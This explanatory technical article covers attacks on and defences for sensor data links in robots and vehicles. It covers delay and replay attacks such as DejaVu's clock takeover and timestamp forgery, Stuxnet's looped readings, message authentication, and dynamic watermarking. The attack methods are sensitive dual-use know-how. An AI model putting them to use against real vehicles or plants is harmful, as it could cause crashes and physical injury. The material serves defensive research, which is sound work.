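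| Maps | The supplier, or anyone who controls its update server | Signed maps with a version number and expiry date |
| Messages from other vehicles | Anyone with a suitable radio | Signatures backed by certificates |

Sensor wiring carries settings as well as readings. *ConfuSense* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones in which injected messages change a sensor's configuration so that the sensor itself produces misleading output. In the experiments, this could stall the drone's Kalman filter and stop its control calculations. The drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from its path, and existing countermeasures were ineffective. A flight controller can reduce the risk by regularly reading the settings back and comparing them with the intended ones.

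CAN messages are labelled by content, such as wheel speed, and carry no proof of who sent them, so any controller on the bus can send a false wheel speed. The usual remedy is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), a protocol from AUTOSAR, the car industry's software partnership. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* describes it as a way to verify the authenticity and freshness of messages between a vehicle's controllers. Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues report in *Beyond Ethernet* (2025) that hundreds of millions of automotive systems have used SecOC, but that its dependence on software creates complications. They propose reusing MACsec, which encrypts Ethernet links, as the basis for an equivalent on CAN.

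ROS 2 has a security layer, Secure ROS 2, that adds authentication, encryption and access control, but developers have to turn it on and configure it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists three design flaws, which researchers published in 2022, that let someone keep access they should have lost. The survey also cites a count of 643 services in 34 countries that used the messaging system underneath ROS 2 and were reachable from the open internet. *Securing Swarms* (2025) argues that Secure ROS 2 alone doesn't guarantee security and recommends adding intrusion detection.

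Network cameras often require a password to start a stream, then send the video unencrypted. A compromised switch or recorder on the path can replace the pictures. A timestamp shown in the video doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can redraw it. Encryption protects the stream if the receiver also checks the camera's certificate. Some cameras also sign their video, so a receiver can still verify it after it has passed through a recorder.

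**Cloud telemetry** usually travels over an encrypted connection, but that protection ends at the first server. If the server puts the data in a queue or database, later readers, including software agents that read feeds through tools, can't tell whether someone changed it there. A signature that the robot attaches to each message survives these steps.

An attacker can replay a **map** long after it was made. Last year's map still has a valid signature, but it may show a doorway that builders have since closed off. The robot therefore has to reject any map that has expired or is older than the one it already holds.

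Messages from other vehicles can carry a certificate showing that the sender belongs to the system, but a vehicle with valid credentials can still report an accident that never happened. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that when robots share information, the receiver has to establish who made a claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it.

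Researchers have studied the links between sensor and agent much less than cameras and laser scanners. Liu and colleagues collected records of 58 attacks and 61 defences for robots with large AI models, but only 6 of the attacks and 2 of the defences concern middleware, networks or external services. A lack of published attacks on a link is therefore only weak evidence that the link is safe.

### Five kinds of tampering

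An attacker who controls a link can interfere with the data in several ways:

- **Changing** alters the content of a message, for instance by turning "person at 3 metres" into "person at 30 metres".
- **Dropping** removes messages, so the robot has to act on its last scan or on none.
- **Reordering** delivers genuine messages in the wrong sequence, which can make an approaching person appear to walk away.
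- **Delaying** delivers genuine messages in the right sequence but too late.
- **Substituting** replaces a whole message with another, which the attacker may have invented, recorded earlier or taken from a different sensor.

Dropping, reordering or delaying messages leaves their content genuine, so a check for implausible images or scans is unlikely to detect it. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests seven timing patterns, including frozen frames, random jitter, reversed order and a slowly growing lag, and links them to innocent causes such as network congestion and clock drift. A timing alarm therefore shows that the data are unsafe to use, but it doesn't prove an attack.

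### Why a single late frame matters

Cameras and LiDARs take measurements at different moments and rates, so software must match images with scans before combining the data. It usually pairs the image and scan with the closest timestamps, if the gap is within a set tolerance. It doesn't check whether they show the same scene, so a wrong timestamp causes it to pair an image with the wrong scan.

When a robot car and an oncoming car are each travelling at 50 km/h, the distance between them shrinks by 2.8 metres in 0.1 seconds, which is one frame for a LiDAR that scans ten times per second. If the scan is one frame late, it shows the oncoming car 2.8 metres farther away than the camera does. The software may then place the car in the wrong position, report two cars or discard the detection because the sensor readings don't match.

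*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in an attack called DejaVu. The researchers delayed the camera or LiDAR data by one to five frames in recorded drives from two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and ran three existing models on them without retraining. Two models detected objects, and the third tracked them from frame to frame. The table gives the scores for cars, on scales where 100 is perfect.

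| Model and delay | No delay | LiDAR late | Camera late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection, one frame | 84.1 | 9.7 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detection, one frame | 88.8 | 30.5 | 82.2 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking, three frames | 82.1 | 81.3 | 22.1 | 81.3 |

One late LiDAR frame cut MVXNet's detection accuracy by 88.5%, and by less for pedestrians (60.9%) and cyclists (55.1%). Delaying the camera feed made no difference, which suggests that the model hardly uses the camera to locate objects. A second sensor therefore gives little protection if the model relies almost entirely on the first.

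The tracker, by contrast, was more vulnerable to delays in the camera feed. A delay of three frames cut its accuracy by 73%, and the number of times it confused one car with another rose from 10 to 78. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a tracker recognises cars mainly by their appearance, which an image shows in more detail than a LiDAR scan does.

When both streams were five frames late, the tracker's score fell by only 1.4%, because the streams still matched each other. Random delays of up to five frames in both streams broke the match and cut the score by 60.5%. Even the matched delay could be dangerous, because five frames is half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in that time.

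The detection scores may somewhat overstate the danger. A standard test counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. At a required overlap of 50%, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume, a four-metre car counts as missed once its box is more than 1.3 metres too far forward or back. The machine may still have detected a car and may brake for it. BEVFusion's score also stayed at 30.5 as the LiDAR delay grew from one frame to five. If movement explained the whole loss, longer delays should have lowered the score further.

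An independent study, *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* by Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, supports the main finding. They tested four other detectors in four traffic scenes, with delays of at least 0.2 seconds. In urban traffic, a 0.2-second delay in the LiDAR data cut the share of vehicles found from 84% to 20% for one detector, from 89% to 23% for another and from 67% to 21% for a third. For the fourth, VirConv-L, the share fell only from 83% to 76%.

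Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute the fourth detector's resilience to early fusion, which combines raw sensor data before the software has extracted objects from them. But they tested only one detector of each type, and MVXNet, which also uses early fusion, did very badly in the DejaVu tests. A buyer should therefore test the particular model with delayed data instead of judging its resilience by its type.

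### DejaVu on hardware and in simulation

Shifting frames in a recording shows what a delay does, but not whether an attacker could cause one, so Shahriar and colleagues built a small vehicle network from four Raspberry Pi computers. One sent recorded camera images, another sent recorded LiDAR scans, and a third combined them. The attacker controlled the fourth, which sent no sensor data.

The attacker's computer took over the network's clock and repeatedly set the time back. Devices on such a network synchronise to whichever clock advertises the best quality, and the protocol has no built-in way to authenticate that claim. The camera and LiDAR computers recovered at different speeds, so their timestamps no longer reflected when they had captured the data. The fusion software, which allowed a gap of 0.1 seconds, therefore accepted pairs of camera and LiDAR data captured further apart than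 that. The sensor computers briefly stopped sending data each time the clock went backwards, which left a trace of the attack.

In an earlier version of the work, Shahriar and colleagues directly forged the timestamps of eleven LiDAR messages by adding five seconds to each. They left the scans unchanged and in order. The software then matched camera images with scans from the wrong moments.

The simulation ran the Autoware driving system in a virtual district of Tokyo. Autoware commonly runs without ROS 2's security features, so a malicious program could pose as the car's three LiDARs and mix old scans, with new timestamps, into the genuine data. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the car's localisation, and it ran into a kerb.

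These cases show that stale data can lead to a crash, but Shahriar and colleagues give no success rates for them and did not test a real vehicle. The attacker also needs access to the vehicle's internal network and detailed knowledge of it. Ordinary variations in network delay could make the timing harder to control.

### Detecting streams that have drifted apart

Software can compare camera images with LiDAR scans to check whether they show the same moment. Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector on normal data to learn how closely three consecutive images and scans usually match. Its score is the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal case, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Against constant delays, it scored 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. Random delays were harder to detect, with scores of 0.92 and 0.88, because some frames still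 matched by chance.

The detector in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks* looks for the alignment that best matches a series of camera images to a series of LiDAR scans. If the best match pairs each image with a scan that arrived later, the LiDAR data is probably delayed. The detector scored 0.95 when either sensor alone was under attack, and 0.92 on most attacks that affected both.

These scores are good, but they don't measure how many false alarms a vehicle would have. Comparing two streams also can't reveal a delay that affects both equally. Detecting such a delay requires another reference, such as the machine's wheel counts or a trustworthy timestamp.

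### Message authentication, step by step

Message authentication lets the receiver detect tampering without judging whether the content looks plausible. The usual method works as follows:

1. The manufacturer or installer stores the same secret key in the sensor and the receiver.
2. The sensor adds a counter, which rises by one with each message, and the time of measurement.
3. The sensor uses the key to compute a short code from the reading, the counter, the time and its own identity. This is the message authentication code, or MAC.
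4. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the result differs.
5. If the codes match, the receiver checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted and that the message is recent enough.

A digital signature serves the same purpose but uses two keys. The sensor signs with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

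Suppose the delivery robot has accepted message 500 from its laser scanner and rejects any message more than 0.1 seconds old. The following table lists messages that could arrive next, each considered separately.

| What arrives | Code | Counter | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 501, "person at 3 metres" | Matches | New | 0.02 seconds old | Accepted |
| Message 501, altered to "30 metres" | Doesn't match | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected as altered |
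| Message 500 again | Matches | Already used | 0.09 seconds old | Rejected as repeated |
| Message 501, held back | Matches | New | 2 seconds old | Rejected as late |
| Message 502, with 501 missing | Matches | Skips a number | 0.02 seconds old | Accepted, with the loss recorded |

An attacker can't change the counter or timestamp on an old message without invalidating its message authentication code, which covers both. The counter check also prevents reordering, because the receiver rejects message 501 if it arrives after 502. To detect a complete loss of messages, the receiver needs a separate timer, since nothing arrives for it to check.

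The repeated message in the table is recent enough to pass the time check and is rejected only because its counter has been used before. The late message has a new counter, so detecting it requires the time check. A system with codes and counters but no timestamps is therefore vulnerable to delay attacks. An attacker could, for example, hold each scan back one millisecond longer than the last. At ten scans per second, the data would be a full second late after 100 seconds, even though every code would be valid, the counters would be in order and the scans would arrive at almost regular intervals.

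A receiver can also test freshness without a shared clock by sending the sensor a random number, which the sensor includes in its next code. If a valid answer arrives within 0.05 seconds, the sensor must have computed the code during that time. Each check requires an extra message, and the sensor has to take a new measurement after receiving the number. Otherwise, it could attach a fresh code to an old reading.

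A robot that rejects a late message still lacks the reading it needed. An attacker who can delay or drop data can still leave the robot without current sensor data, but the robot now detects the problem and can slow down or stop.

### Short codes on small networks

A classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, too few for a full-length authentication code. One common SecOC profile uses a 24-bit code and sends eight bits of the counter, which together take up half the message. A random guess at the code has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. An attacker making 1,000 guesses per second would need 4.7 hours on average, so the receiver should raise an alarm after repeated failures.

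Sending part of the counter is enough because the receiver can fill in the rest. In decimal terms, message 4,512 might carry only "12". If an attacker replays message 4,412, which also ends in 12, the receiver fills in the number as 4,512 and computes a code that doesn't match the one in the message. If too many messages go missing, the receiver can fill in the wrong number, so the devices need a protected way to resynchronize their counters.

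Another profile has a 24-bit code but no counter or timestamp, so it detects altered messages but accepts repeated ones. A buyer therefore has to ask which profile protects each sensor, because a vehicle can use SecOC and still not detect replays.

### Protecting the clocks

The time check depends on accurate clocks. In DejaVu's clock attack, the sensors would have attached valid codes to wrong timestamps. Designers can prevent that particular takeover by fixing in advance which device may act as the main clock and authenticating its messages.

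Authentication doesn't stop an attacker from delaying the clock messages themselves. To set its clock, a device exchanges messages with the main clock and assumes that they take equally long in both directions. If they don't,

clock error = difference between the two travel times ÷ 2

An attacker who adds 0.1 seconds of delay in one direction therefore shifts the clock by 0.05 seconds without altering a message. Finkenzeller and colleagues mention that an attacker could do this purely physically, by lengthening the optical fibre that carries the messages.

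Limiting the total travel time limits the size of this error. A separate clock also helps, since an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 50 microseconds per second is off by only three milliseconds after a minute. If network time suddenly differs from that clock by 50 milliseconds, the machine should treat the network time as suspect. Shahriar and colleagues recommend combining network time, satellite time and local hardware clocks, though an attacker can falsify satellite time as well.

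The time limit should depend on how fast things move. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot moves 15 centimetres during a delay of 0.1 seconds, which may be acceptable. The two cars in the earlier example come 2.8 metres closer in the same time. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for specifying which measurements belong together. In tests on a camera and LiDAR system, the method measured misalignment more accurately than earlier definitions.

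### Keys and computing cost

Anyone who copies the key can produce valid authentication codes, so the key should stay inside a protected chip that computes codes without revealing it. Each sensor needs its own key. Even then, if ten controllers hold the same sensor's key, an attacker who compromises any of them can pose as that sensor. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the receivers hold only the public key. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that stored keys and configuration files can remain weak points even when a robot's ROS 2 security features are on.

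Key management also has to cover repairs and restarts. A technician who replaces a broken scanner needs a secure way to register the new one and cancel the old key. Unless the devices agree on a new key each time they start, the counter must not return to zero after a restart, because old messages would become valid again.

The computing power needed depends on the amount of data. Wheel counts need only a few bytes per message, but an uncompressed high-definition camera can produce about 190 megabytes per second. A modern processor with built-in encryption functions can handle that, while a small sensor chip may need dedicated hardware. A signature takes more computation than a MAC, so the camera can compute a short fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, and sign only the hash.

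Signing less often saves computation but adds delay. If a camera signs its video once per second, the receiver may have to wait up to a second before it can verify a frame. That is acceptable for security recordings but too slow for a robot that has to avoid people. Link encryption such as MACsec runs quickly in network hardware, but it protects data only between one device and the next. A compromised switch can still change the data, so the most important readings also need a message authentication code that the sensor creates and the receiver checks.

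### False readings with valid codes

Authentication and encryption don't protect data from tampering that happens before they are applied. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran malicious code on the computer that controlled a real robot arm. The code had only ordinary user rights and didn't steal any keys. It altered the arm's commands and replaced its position data before Secure ROS 2 had protected them, so Secure ROS 2 authenticated and encrypted the false data.

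In all 200 trials, 100 with Secure ROS 2 and 100 without it, the arm made unauthorised movements while the monitoring screen showed the normal task. The false data arrived with less than three milliseconds of delay and no lost messages, so a timing monitor would have had little to detect.

Checking the content of the data hardly helped when Shen and colleagues tested four detectors against 100 attacks each. A check that values stayed within normal limits missed 98% of the attacks, and a comparison of position with speed missed all of them. A third detector, which looked for the way vibrations normally spread between joints, missed 95%. The best detector, which had learned how genuine data change over time, missed 87%. All four relied on the data stream that the attacker had falsified. An independent camera pointed at the arm would have been much harder for the attacker to fool, but the experiment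 assumed that the monitor didn't have one. The researchers also produced false camera images, but only of the finished task, not as live video.

The attack works only if the victim runs malicious code, which could arrive in a third-party package. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ready-made ROS packages on a public registry. About 4,400 came from outside the main verified publishers, and users had downloaded these 7.6 million times. That doesn't mean any of them were malicious, but an operator should know where each package came from and keep third-party code away from the programs that handle sensor data.

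Shen and colleagues recommend using a protected chip at the sensor to sign each reading together with a counter. Malicious code on the main computer could not then forge readings or replay old ones, though it could still drop or delay them. They did not test this remedy. Signing is also harder when software legitimately changes the data, for instance by compressing an image or removing noise from a scan, because the original signature no longer matches. The receiver must either get the original data as well or trust the program that made the changes.

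Moving the key closer to the sensor reduces the number of programs that could misuse it, but an attacker who compromises the sensor's own computer can still have false readings signed without extracting the key from its protected chip. The forged LiDAR timestamps in the DejaVu test are an example, since a compromised sensor computer would have put valid codes on them. But authentication would have stopped the malicious program, which had no key, from posing as three LiDARs in the simulation.

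Checking for a valid code can't detect a counterfeit laser pulse or satellite signal. It also can't detect that a camera is pointed at a screen showing yesterday's corridor, because each picture gets a new counter, the current time and a valid code. Detecting that kind of replay requires evidence from the scene. Physical watermarks, for example, are small secret movements whose effects should appear in live readings.

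## Detecting recorded sensor streams that are played back

The best-known replay attack on a physical process is Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An early version attacked the valves that controlled the flow of uranium gas through the plant's centrifuges. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), this version first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them in a loop to the control room and the automatic alarms while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The plant's own control program kept running during the attack, but on false inputs.

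McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the malware waited to record until the plant reached a steady state, which could take about 30 days. For example, certain valves had to stay unchanged for 300 successive snapshots, and most of the pressure readings had to be in their expected range. The malware then took 21 snapshots, one second apart. The attack was meant to raise the pressure to five times its normal level, at which the gas can turn solid.

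According to Langner's analysis of the code, Stuxnet's later and more famous attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the normal control program and did not replay recorded data. Any display would have kept showing the last speeds in memory. These frozen values looked right because centrifuge speed is constant in normal operation. Many accounts mistakenly attribute the replay to this attack, including *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), an influential paper by Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar.

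It is uncertain how much damage either attack did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem that affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. But Langner cautions that something else could have caused the trouble at Natanz, and McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the valve attack worked.

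### Why a recording passes a residual test

A program could detect a 21-second loop by comparing new readings with old ones, because real sensor noise never repeats exactly. An attacker can avoid detection by making a longer recording or adding a little fresh noise. The check also causes false alarms with cameras. *SurFi* (2019), a study of looped surveillance video, points out that genuine footage of an empty corridor looks nearly identical from one hour to the next.

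A residual test is the next thing to try, and its standard form is the chi-squared detector. For a single sensor, it computes

score = sum of (residual² ÷ normal variance of the residual) over the last *N* readings

In normal operation each term averages 1, so the score averages *N*. With ten readings, an alarm threshold of 23.2 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The detector reacts to one very large residual or several moderately large ones. With several sensors, it also accounts for how their residuals normally vary together.

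A recording of normal steady-state operation has residuals of normal size. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, describe such data as statistically correct, which is why traditional detectors accept them. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate therefore raises an alarm 1% of the time whether or not there is an attack.

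The only awkward moment for the attacker is the start. The detector predicts the next reading from its current estimate, which may not match the first recorded value. But the detector also updates its estimate from the recording, so the mismatch usually fades. For a single quantity, each new reading multiplies the mismatch by two factors:

- the share of a deviation that is left after the controller has corrected it
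- the share of a wrong prediction that is left after the filter has taken in a reading, which is 1 − *K*

Suppose the controller removes half of any deviation at each step, and *K* is 0.2, as in the earlier satellite example. The factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so each step shrinks the mismatch to 40% of its previous size. A mismatch of five metres shrinks to about half a millimetre after ten readings.

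Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, set out the conditions under which a replay can succeed. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, give the main one for a machine with many interacting quantities. The two factors become the matrix

(*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*)

*A* describes how the machine's state changes by itself, *B* how commands change it, *L* how the controller reacts to the estimate, and *C* what the sensors measure. *I* is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 in multiplication. If repeated multiplication by the matrix built from these terms shrinks every mismatch, the detection rate under replay falls to the false alarm rate. If some mismatch grows, the residuals grow with it and the ordinary detector catches the replay without any additions.

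A defender can't rely on the second case, in which the matrix is unstable. For a single quantity, both factors are below 1 in any stable, well-tuned system, so the replay always looks like normal data. Only interactions between several quantities can make the matrix unstable. An engineer could tune a machine to make it unstable, but would then be choosing the settings for detection instead of good control.

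### A secret movement in every command

A controller can detect a recording by using a physical watermark, a small random amount that it adds to each command and keeps secret. It checks whether the watermark's effect appears in the readings that follow. A recording contains the effects of earlier watermarks, not the current one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, the random number that a receiver sends in the freshness check described earlier. The response to the watermark comes from the machine's physics, so the check also works on recordings that someone introduced before the data received a counter or timestamp.

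In a simple example, each reading equals the last secret input plus sensor noise. The secret inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their variance is 0.25, and the noise has a variance of 1. The controller knows what it added, so it can subtract it:

residual = reading − secret input

With live data, this leaves only the noise, with a variance of 1. In a replay, the reading contains an old secret input, and the controller subtracts the current one, which is unrelated to it. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the residual's variance is now

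0.25 (old input) + 1 (noise) + 0.25 (current input) = 1.5

One of two ways to look for the change is a **variance test**, here the chi-squared detector, which adds up the squared residuals. Over 100 readings, the total averages 100 with live data and 150 with replayed data. An alarm threshold of 135.8 gives a 1% false alarm rate and catches about 74% of replays.

A **correlation test** multiplies each residual by the secret input that the controller subtracted, then adds up the products. With live data the two are unrelated, so positive and negative products roughly cancel, and the total averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. In a replay, every residual contains the current secret input with a minus sign, so the total averages −25, with a standard deviation of about 6.6. An alarm for any total below −11.6 also has a false alarm rate of about 1%, but it catches about 98% of replays.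 The variance test doesn't use this negative correlation and treats the mismatched inputs only as extra noise.

| Standard deviation of secret input | Readings | Variance test catches | Correlation test catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 8% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 400 | 27% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 74% | 98% |

If the watermark is half as large, the correlation test needs about four times as many readings to detect a replay. At ten readings per second, a test that took 10 seconds would then take 40. Running a test with a 1% false alarm rate every ten seconds produces a false alarm about every 17 minutes on average.

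The correlation test can also help tell a replay from a fault. A sensor that has become noisier raises the variance but leaves the sum of products near zero. However, a motor that has stopped responding to commands looks just like a replay. If the controller stores its past secret inputs, it can compare the readings with those too. A match with the inputs from two seconds ago would show that the data are two seconds late.

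Researchers usually call the combination of the two tests dynamic watermarking. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* uses it to try to ensure that a sensor can't significantly distort its readings without being detected. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, by Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), gives a version of the guarantee for machines that follow linear equations. If the residuals keep their normal variance and stay uncorrelated with the secret inputs indefinitely, the average size of the falsification must be zero. This guarantee applies only over the long run, so a short attack could still do its damage before enough evidence builds up to detect it.

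### What the watermark costs

The watermark makes the machine move less precisely and its motors work harder. Control engineers often measure both effects with the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) cost, which adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues simulated a replay attack on a plant with four water tanks and two pumps. The watermark raised the LQG cost by 30%, with the detector set to a 5% false alarm rate. That is a large increase for a machine that runs all day and may never be attacked.

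Designers usually set a limit on performance loss and then choose the watermark that makes replays easiest to detect within that limit. For linear machines, the performance loss and the rise in the chi-squared detector's average score are both proportional to the watermark's variance. Suppose that one unit of variance in a robot's steering raises the score by 4 and the loss by 2, while one unit in its speed raises the score by 3 and the loss by 1. If the loss can be at most 1, watermarking only the steering raises the score by up to 2 and watermarking only the speed raises it by up to 3, so the whole watermark should be applied to speed.

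That answer is best on average, but it puts no watermark in the steering, so an attacker could replay data unnoticed from a sensor that responds only to steering. Porter and colleagues' guarantee requires some secret movement in every control input. A defender who chooses this watermark should therefore check which sensors still respond to it.

In standard linear control, the size of the watermark doesn't change the best controller settings, so engineers can add a watermark to an existing machine without redesigning its controller. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) examines whether this also holds for controllers that guard against rare, large errors, a goal that suits many robots working near people.

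Other designs try to reduce the drawbacks of watermarking. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Some apply the watermark only at intervals, which saves effort but leaves gaps in which a replay goes unchecked. Others switch it on when the residuals look unusual. A third kind leaves the commands alone and passes each sensor's output through a secret, changing filter, which the controller reverses. This doesn't disturb the machine, but, like message authentication, it can't detect readings that were already false when they reached the filter.

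### Tests on a Segway and a small rover

Porter, Joshi and colleagues tested dynamic watermarking on a Segway robot that drove down a 16-metre hallway at 0.6 metres per second. The robot estimated its position from a LiDAR and its wheel counts. To learn what normal residuals looked like, they first made 40 runs without a watermark and then 40 with one. For each attack, they then made ten runs with the watermark and ten without.

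The relevant attack replaced all the feedback with false readings from a simulation of the robot's normal behaviour, not from a real recording. The researchers matched the noise in these readings so that the residuals would look normal. The table shows the share of time steps with an alarm during the attack. The cumulative-sum and moving-average detectors are variants of the residual test that also use earlier residuals.

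| Detector | 5% false alarm rate | 3% false alarm rate | 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Cumulative sum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving average | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Watermark, 20 readings | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Watermark, 30 readings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three detectors without a watermark raised fewer alarms under attack than in normal driving, probably because the simulated noise was tidier than the real noise. All four detectors responded clearly to a cruder attack that added random noise, so the failures weren't due to a faulty setup.

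The watermark almost doubled the robot's average location error, from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres. That hardly matters in a hallway, but it might for an arm that has to place a part precisely. The false alarm rates are a bigger obstacle to everyday use. The robot took about 21 readings per second, so a 1% rate means one false alarm every five seconds on average. These would come in clusters, because successive windows share most of their readings, but a machine that stopped for each one would still be useless. Porter and colleagues report how often the alarm was on, but not how long it took to first go off. A window of 20 to 30 readings covers roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds, which suggests the rough scale of the delay.

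Watermark detection is easiest when a vehicle drives in a straight line at constant speed, because a given command always has the same effect. When the vehicle turns or changes speed, the effect of the watermark and the normal size of the residuals change too. A detector with fixed settings may raise false alarms in every bend or miss attacks there. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) address this in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* by rescaling the residuals at every step according to what is normal at that point.

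*Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Dey and colleagues, 2020) tested an improved version of dynamic watermarking on a one-tenth-scale rover. The rover drove laps of a 38.8-metre track with several turns, at up to 1.8 metres per second. A motion capture system measured its position and heading, and onboard sensors measured its speed and rate of turn. This time the researchers replayed real recordings, starting 15 seconds into the lap, and the rover soon strayed from its path. They stopped it by remote control if it left the track area.

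The detector used windows of 15 readings and a threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.2%. In the 20 attacked runs, its score kept exceeding the threshold as the attack went on. The researchers call the detection quick and repeatable, but they give no average delay. They also ran 200 simulated attacks on a detailed model of a full-size car. The replay started after 50 seconds and the score jumped immediately, although the researchers had blended the real readings into the recorded ones over 0.15 seconds to hide the switch.

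These are good results, and the false alarm rate is a fifth of the lowest in the Segway tests. At 20 readings per second, it would still mean a false alarm every 25 seconds on average. The rover also had an advantage that most robots lack, because the researchers had worked out the normal residuals for each point of the lap from 100 earlier runs. A delivery robot with a fixed route could collect such data, but one that chooses its own route would need an accurate model of how it moves.

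### When the machine itself changes

Even on a fixed route, a robot responds differently when it carries a heavy load, its tyres are worn or the floor is wet. The watermark's effect then differs slightly from the predicted effect. The mismatch causes false alarms or forces the operator to raise the threshold.

DynaMark handles part of this problem by changing the watermark while the machine runs. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error, sets the watermark's strength from the machine's readings and the detector's current estimate of the chance of an attack. It keeps the secret movements small in normal operation and increases them when something looks wrong. Aftabi and colleagues tested DynaMark on an emulator of an industrial machine tool controller, a simulated spring system and a real stepper motor. DynaMark detected replays faster than fixed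 watermarks and disturbed control less.

The approach still needs data from normal operation to build a simulator, tuning for each process, and a safe upper limit on the movements. In principle, it can also be slow to detect a replay, because the program strengthens the watermark only after the first hint of one, and that hint takes longer to appear if the watermark is very small in normal operation.

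*DynaMark* learns its policy from data, while *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) chooses a watermark for nonlinear machines using mathematical limits on how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. For a linear machine, an engineer can instead calculate exactly how a watermark changes the residuals and control performance. The nonlinear method leaves the existing controller and detector in place.

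### Attackers who know the watermark

The method fails if the attacker can read the commands. Someone who knows the current secret input and how the machine responds to it can add that response to an old recording, which will then pass every test. The malicious code that Shen and colleagues ran on a robot arm's computer, described earlier, altered the arm's commands, so it could have seen a watermark too. A protected chip close to the motors should therefore add the secret inputs, after the commands have left the last program that an attacker might control.

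The small movements the controller adds also have to be unpredictable. If the controller reuses a list of random numbers, or starts from the same point after each restart, an attacker can learn the sequence. Watching the machine from outside is less useful to an attacker. A camera could in theory capture the movements, but the attacker would have to measure them, calculate the sensor's response and insert it before the next reading was due.

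An attacker can also alter live readings instead of replacing them. If the attacker adds a false offset to the robot's real position, the readings still contain the watermark's effect, so the correlation test doesn't detect the attack. The variance test may catch a crude offset. But Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the machine's equations, and can inject commands as well as falsify readings, can push the machine off course while the residuals return to normal. The long-run guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the attacker changes only the readings.

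One proposed defence is a **moving target**, an extra subsystem with its own sensors whose behaviour changes in a secret, random way and depends on the state of the main machine. An attacker who disturbs the machine also disturbs the subsystem, but can't calculate what its sensors should report. In a simulation of water tanks, an attacker who knew the secret changes could shift the water levels without being detected, while one who knew only their statistics was easily caught. The defence requires extra hardware, and the simulated version added four quantities and two sensors to the system. Nobody has shown how to build such a subsystem into an ordinary mobile robot.

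When an attacker may control the robot's main computer, it is more practical to check the robot's reported data against an independent view. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) estimates a robot arm's joint angles from an overhead camera and compares them with the angles the arm reports. It assumes nobody can tamper with the camera, so the operator has to keep it off the robot's network.

### Watermarks in video

The calculations so far involve a few numbers, such as position and speed. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and no simple equation predicts how each pixel will change when a robot arm moves slightly. People walking past and changes in the light also alter the image far more than the watermark does.

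*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses two learned models to detect replayed video. One compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The other predicts how that list will change, given the robot arm's last command, including the secret watermark added to it. The residual is the difference between the predicted and actual lists. A detector combines the evidence from the residuals over successive groups of images into a probability of attack. If that probability stays high, a simple backup controller brings the arm smoothly to a stop without using the camera.

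As in the worked example, a replay raises the variance of the residual above its normal level. The increase is the variance of the old secret inputs plus that of the current ones, each scaled by how strongly a command affects the compressed image. If the secret movement barely changes the picture, that scale is close to zero and the watermark can't reveal the replay. Errors in the learned prediction also make replays harder to detect, because they raise the normal variance.

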